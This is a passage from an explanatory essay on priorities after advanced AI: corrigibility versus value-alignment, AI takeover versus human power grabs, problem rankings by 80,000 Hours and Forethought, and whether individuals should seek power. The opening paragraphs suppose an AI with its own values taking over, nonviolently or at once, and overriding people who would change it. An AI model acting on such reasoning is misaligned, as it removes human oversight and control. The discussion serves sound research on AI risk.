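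Another trade-off is between AI that simply obeys and AI that has good values of its own. Forethought distinguishes *value-alignment*, where an AI wants to do good, from *corrigibility*, where it lets people correct it. A corrigible AI gives people a chance to fix their mistakes, but it may also obey a dictator. An AI with good values could refuse to help with a coup and might question a leader's selfish plans. Its values could also limit the harm if people lost control. For example, an AI that cared a little about humanity might take over without violence, leave people to govern Earth and use the rest of space for something with at least some value.

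The second line of defence could be worth a lot. If giving AI better values raised V_A from 0 to 0.02, the expected value of the future would rise by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, as much as from preventing every human power grab in the worked example. That gain would outweigh an increase in the risk of AI takeover from 20% to as much as 25%. But if people can't reliably give AI good values, V_A stays near zero, and there is no gain to offset any increase in the risk.

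In the comments on Davidson's announcement, one reader feared that nobody could change a value-aligned AI's values if they turned out to be terrible. The same reader expected a powerful AI with its own values to take over at once, because many people would disagree with those values and it would have no other way to enforce them. Another commenter agreed that it would be bad to build such an AI in a single step, but argued that developers already train models to refuse to help with bombs or coups. As models become more capable and attempts to misuse them more complicated, this training will increasingly mean teaching them values, so developers will need to learn to do that safely.

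MacAskill would like AI to be unsure about ethics and motivated to find out what is right, since an AI that can correct its moral mistakes doesn't need perfect values from the start. He doesn't expect companies to build AI this way, because they will probably want models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy.

### Measures that help on several fronts

Other measures involve less of a trade-off. Audits of AI models and good information security help against both kinds of takeover. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

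Suppose such checks lowered the probabilities of AI takeover and a human power grab by one percentage point each. In the worked example, the gain would be about 0.00095 + 0.0005, or roughly 0.0014. Raising V_C from 0.10 to 0.102 would produce the same gain. Checks on AI can therefore be a good use of effort even for someone who thinks the greatest potential gains lie in collective decisions, if the checks are much easier to achieve than improvements in those decisions.

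Measures against coups could also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that giving a government more oversight of AI companies may prevent a coup by an executive but make one by an official easier. Publicising the danger might give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to seize power before somebody else does. A commenter on Davidson's announcement imagined leaders "mitigating" the risk of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. Audits are safer in this respect than detailed plans of how a coup might work, because a would-be dictator can't do much with an audit.

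AI that helps people deliberate could improve almost every decision covered here. MacAskill suggests tools for checking facts, making forecasts, negotiating and advising politicians, along with an independent agency that rates models on whether they improve their users' judgement. The same technology could produce persuasive falsehoods faster than anyone can check them. But he guesses that people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, partly because governments are slow to adopt new tools. Donors could also pay for AI to research these questions as soon as it is good enough, perhaps in time to inform the most important decisions.

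Temporary commitments would limit the damage from mistakes. A law on digital minds could expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed it. The deadline could instead come after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing, in case change sped up so much that 20 years was too long to wait. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

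Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a more recent precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the US to join. An expiry date would do little against a ruler who could ignore the law, so this measure protects V_C better than it prevents power grabs.

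Early rules for space could do both. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. Rules against grabbing resources within the solar system would make this harder, and rules for other stars would affect how people use almost everything within reach. MacAskill suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Hardly anyone has a financial interest in other stars yet, so such a clause might meet little resistance. Someone would still have to enforce it after space travel became cheap.

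### How organisations rank the problems

80,000 Hours currently ranks power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Small Wars Journal (2026) gave the same order in January. A group of emerging challenges comes next, including the treatment of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, space governance and AI tools for better decisions. Most work on collective decision failure therefore ranks fourth, under several headings.

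80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016, but until recently its main profile on the subject was about misaligned AI. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes how it has since expanded its coverage to other problems that AI could cause. The organisation is fairly sure that the exact order of its list is wrong somewhere. *New 80k problem profile*, by the writer of its profile on power concentration, warns that the profile doesn't represent a consensus.

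Forethought gives more prominence to the quality of the future. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill names six high-priority areas besides AI takeover and engineered pandemics: preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, giving AI good values, deciding what rights AI should have, and using AI to improve reasoning and cooperation. He doesn't quantify their importance. He also suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on achieving very good futures generally deserves more priority than work on preventing astronomical suffering, partly because suffering on that scale is hard to prevent.

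Preventing AI takeover can deserve top priority even if takeover isn't the largest problem. It threatens people alive today as well as the distant future, so people with very different moral views can agree to prevent it. It would probably be harder to reverse than a human power grab, and there are already research programmes and employers for people who want to work on it. Timing is another argument for putting it first. If AI takes over, people lose the chance to improve their collective decisions, but if they keep control, AI may help them with the remaining problems. This is a good reason to postpone some of those problems, but not all of them, because the first claims in space or the first laws on AI ownership may be hard to undo.

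The number of people already working on each problem weakens the case for prioritising AI takeover. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. In 2025 the organisation counted a few dozen working on extreme power concentration. If that means 36 people, the percentage increase from adding one person is about 28 times as large in that field as in AI alignment and control. In the worked example, preventing every AI takeover gains nearly five times as much as preventing every human power grab. If the two problems were equally tractable, an extra person would therefore do about six times as much good working on power grabs as on AI takeover.

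80,000 Hours thinks most people should for now keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, because there are few jobs and a badly executed plan could do harm. But it thinks working on the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help.

Funding is also uneven. Besides the $4 million public grant round, work on power concentration had some private funding available in September 2025. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that work to prevent engineered pandemics receives $1 billion to $2 billion a year. MacAskill and Trammell think private savings could be especially useful for Flourishing, because the foundation Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't want to fund many of the areas involved.

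These rankings don't imply that everyone should work on the same problem. People tend to do the easiest useful work first, so each extra person tends to add less. Exploring a neglected problem can also show others whether it is worth working on. 80,000 Hours thinks a person could have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, which could outweigh a large difference between problems. MacAskill and Trammell also expect personal fit to decide many people's choice between Surviving and Flourishing.

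### Should people seek power for themselves?

Forethought considers an argument for seeking as much power as possible. If very few futures are nearly as good as the best, and other people will never come to share your moral view, then almost any future you don't control will be nearly worthless by your standards. Forethought replies that people should act mainly on the possibility that many humans, AIs and aliens would converge on the same moral view after reflection.

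The reply compares what one person could achieve in each case. Suppose nobody converges and someone has a billionth of all power. The future is then on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If they spent their life seeking power and ended up with 100 times as much, the future would achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

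Now suppose convergence is likely under good conditions, with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Raising the chance of Surviving by 0.001 percentage points would gain 0.00001 × 0.10, which is also one part in a million. Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better. If so, ordinary cooperative work achieves more if people converge than power-seeking does if they don't.

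Someone who thinks convergence is unlikely can still accept this conclusion. If they give convergence a 10% chance, their work would have to raise the chance of Surviving by about 0.009 percentage points to match the expected gain from seeking power. But the comparison assumes that the best possible future matters equally whether or not people converge. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about outcomes on a cosmic scale if people converged, but calls this reason much more debatable.

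Unfortunately, the calculation is least reassuring for people who could seize power. If nobody converges and the head of an AI company has a 2% chance of taking over the world, trying gains 0.02 by his own standards. If people do converge, he would have to remove the entire 20% risk of not surviving or raise Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% to gain as much. He might manage the second by making unusually wise decisions, but few people could be confident of doing so.

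MacAskill therefore gives other reasons against seeking power. People usually achieve more when they pursue things that others want too, and someone who seizes power may not use it as nobly as they expected. He also suggests choosing as if you didn't know which person you would turn out to be. You would then want to make the future better for everyone rather than give one unknown person a larger share of it. A commenter on Davidson's announcement argued, more practically, that only one person or a small group can win a struggle for total control, so almost everybody would do better by joining others to prevent a coup.

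Handing control to a wise leader is harder to dismiss, because the value of the future may be a product of many factors. Suppose the future is worth something only if five decisions all go right. If five independent groups each make one decision, with a 60% chance of getting it right, they all succeed only 8% of the time. A single leader with an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong succeeds half the time, despite being worse at each decision. MacAskill accepts that concentrating decisions can help in this way.

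The advantage disappears if the leader's mistakes are independent. Someone with an independent 50% chance of getting each decision right would get them all right only 3% of the time. A leader who is wise about war could easily be wrong about digital minds, and people may be poor judges of who is wise, especially when judging themselves. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should avoid influence altogether, since the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building it. He prefers ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. He also prefers institutions that let people with different moral views keep some power.
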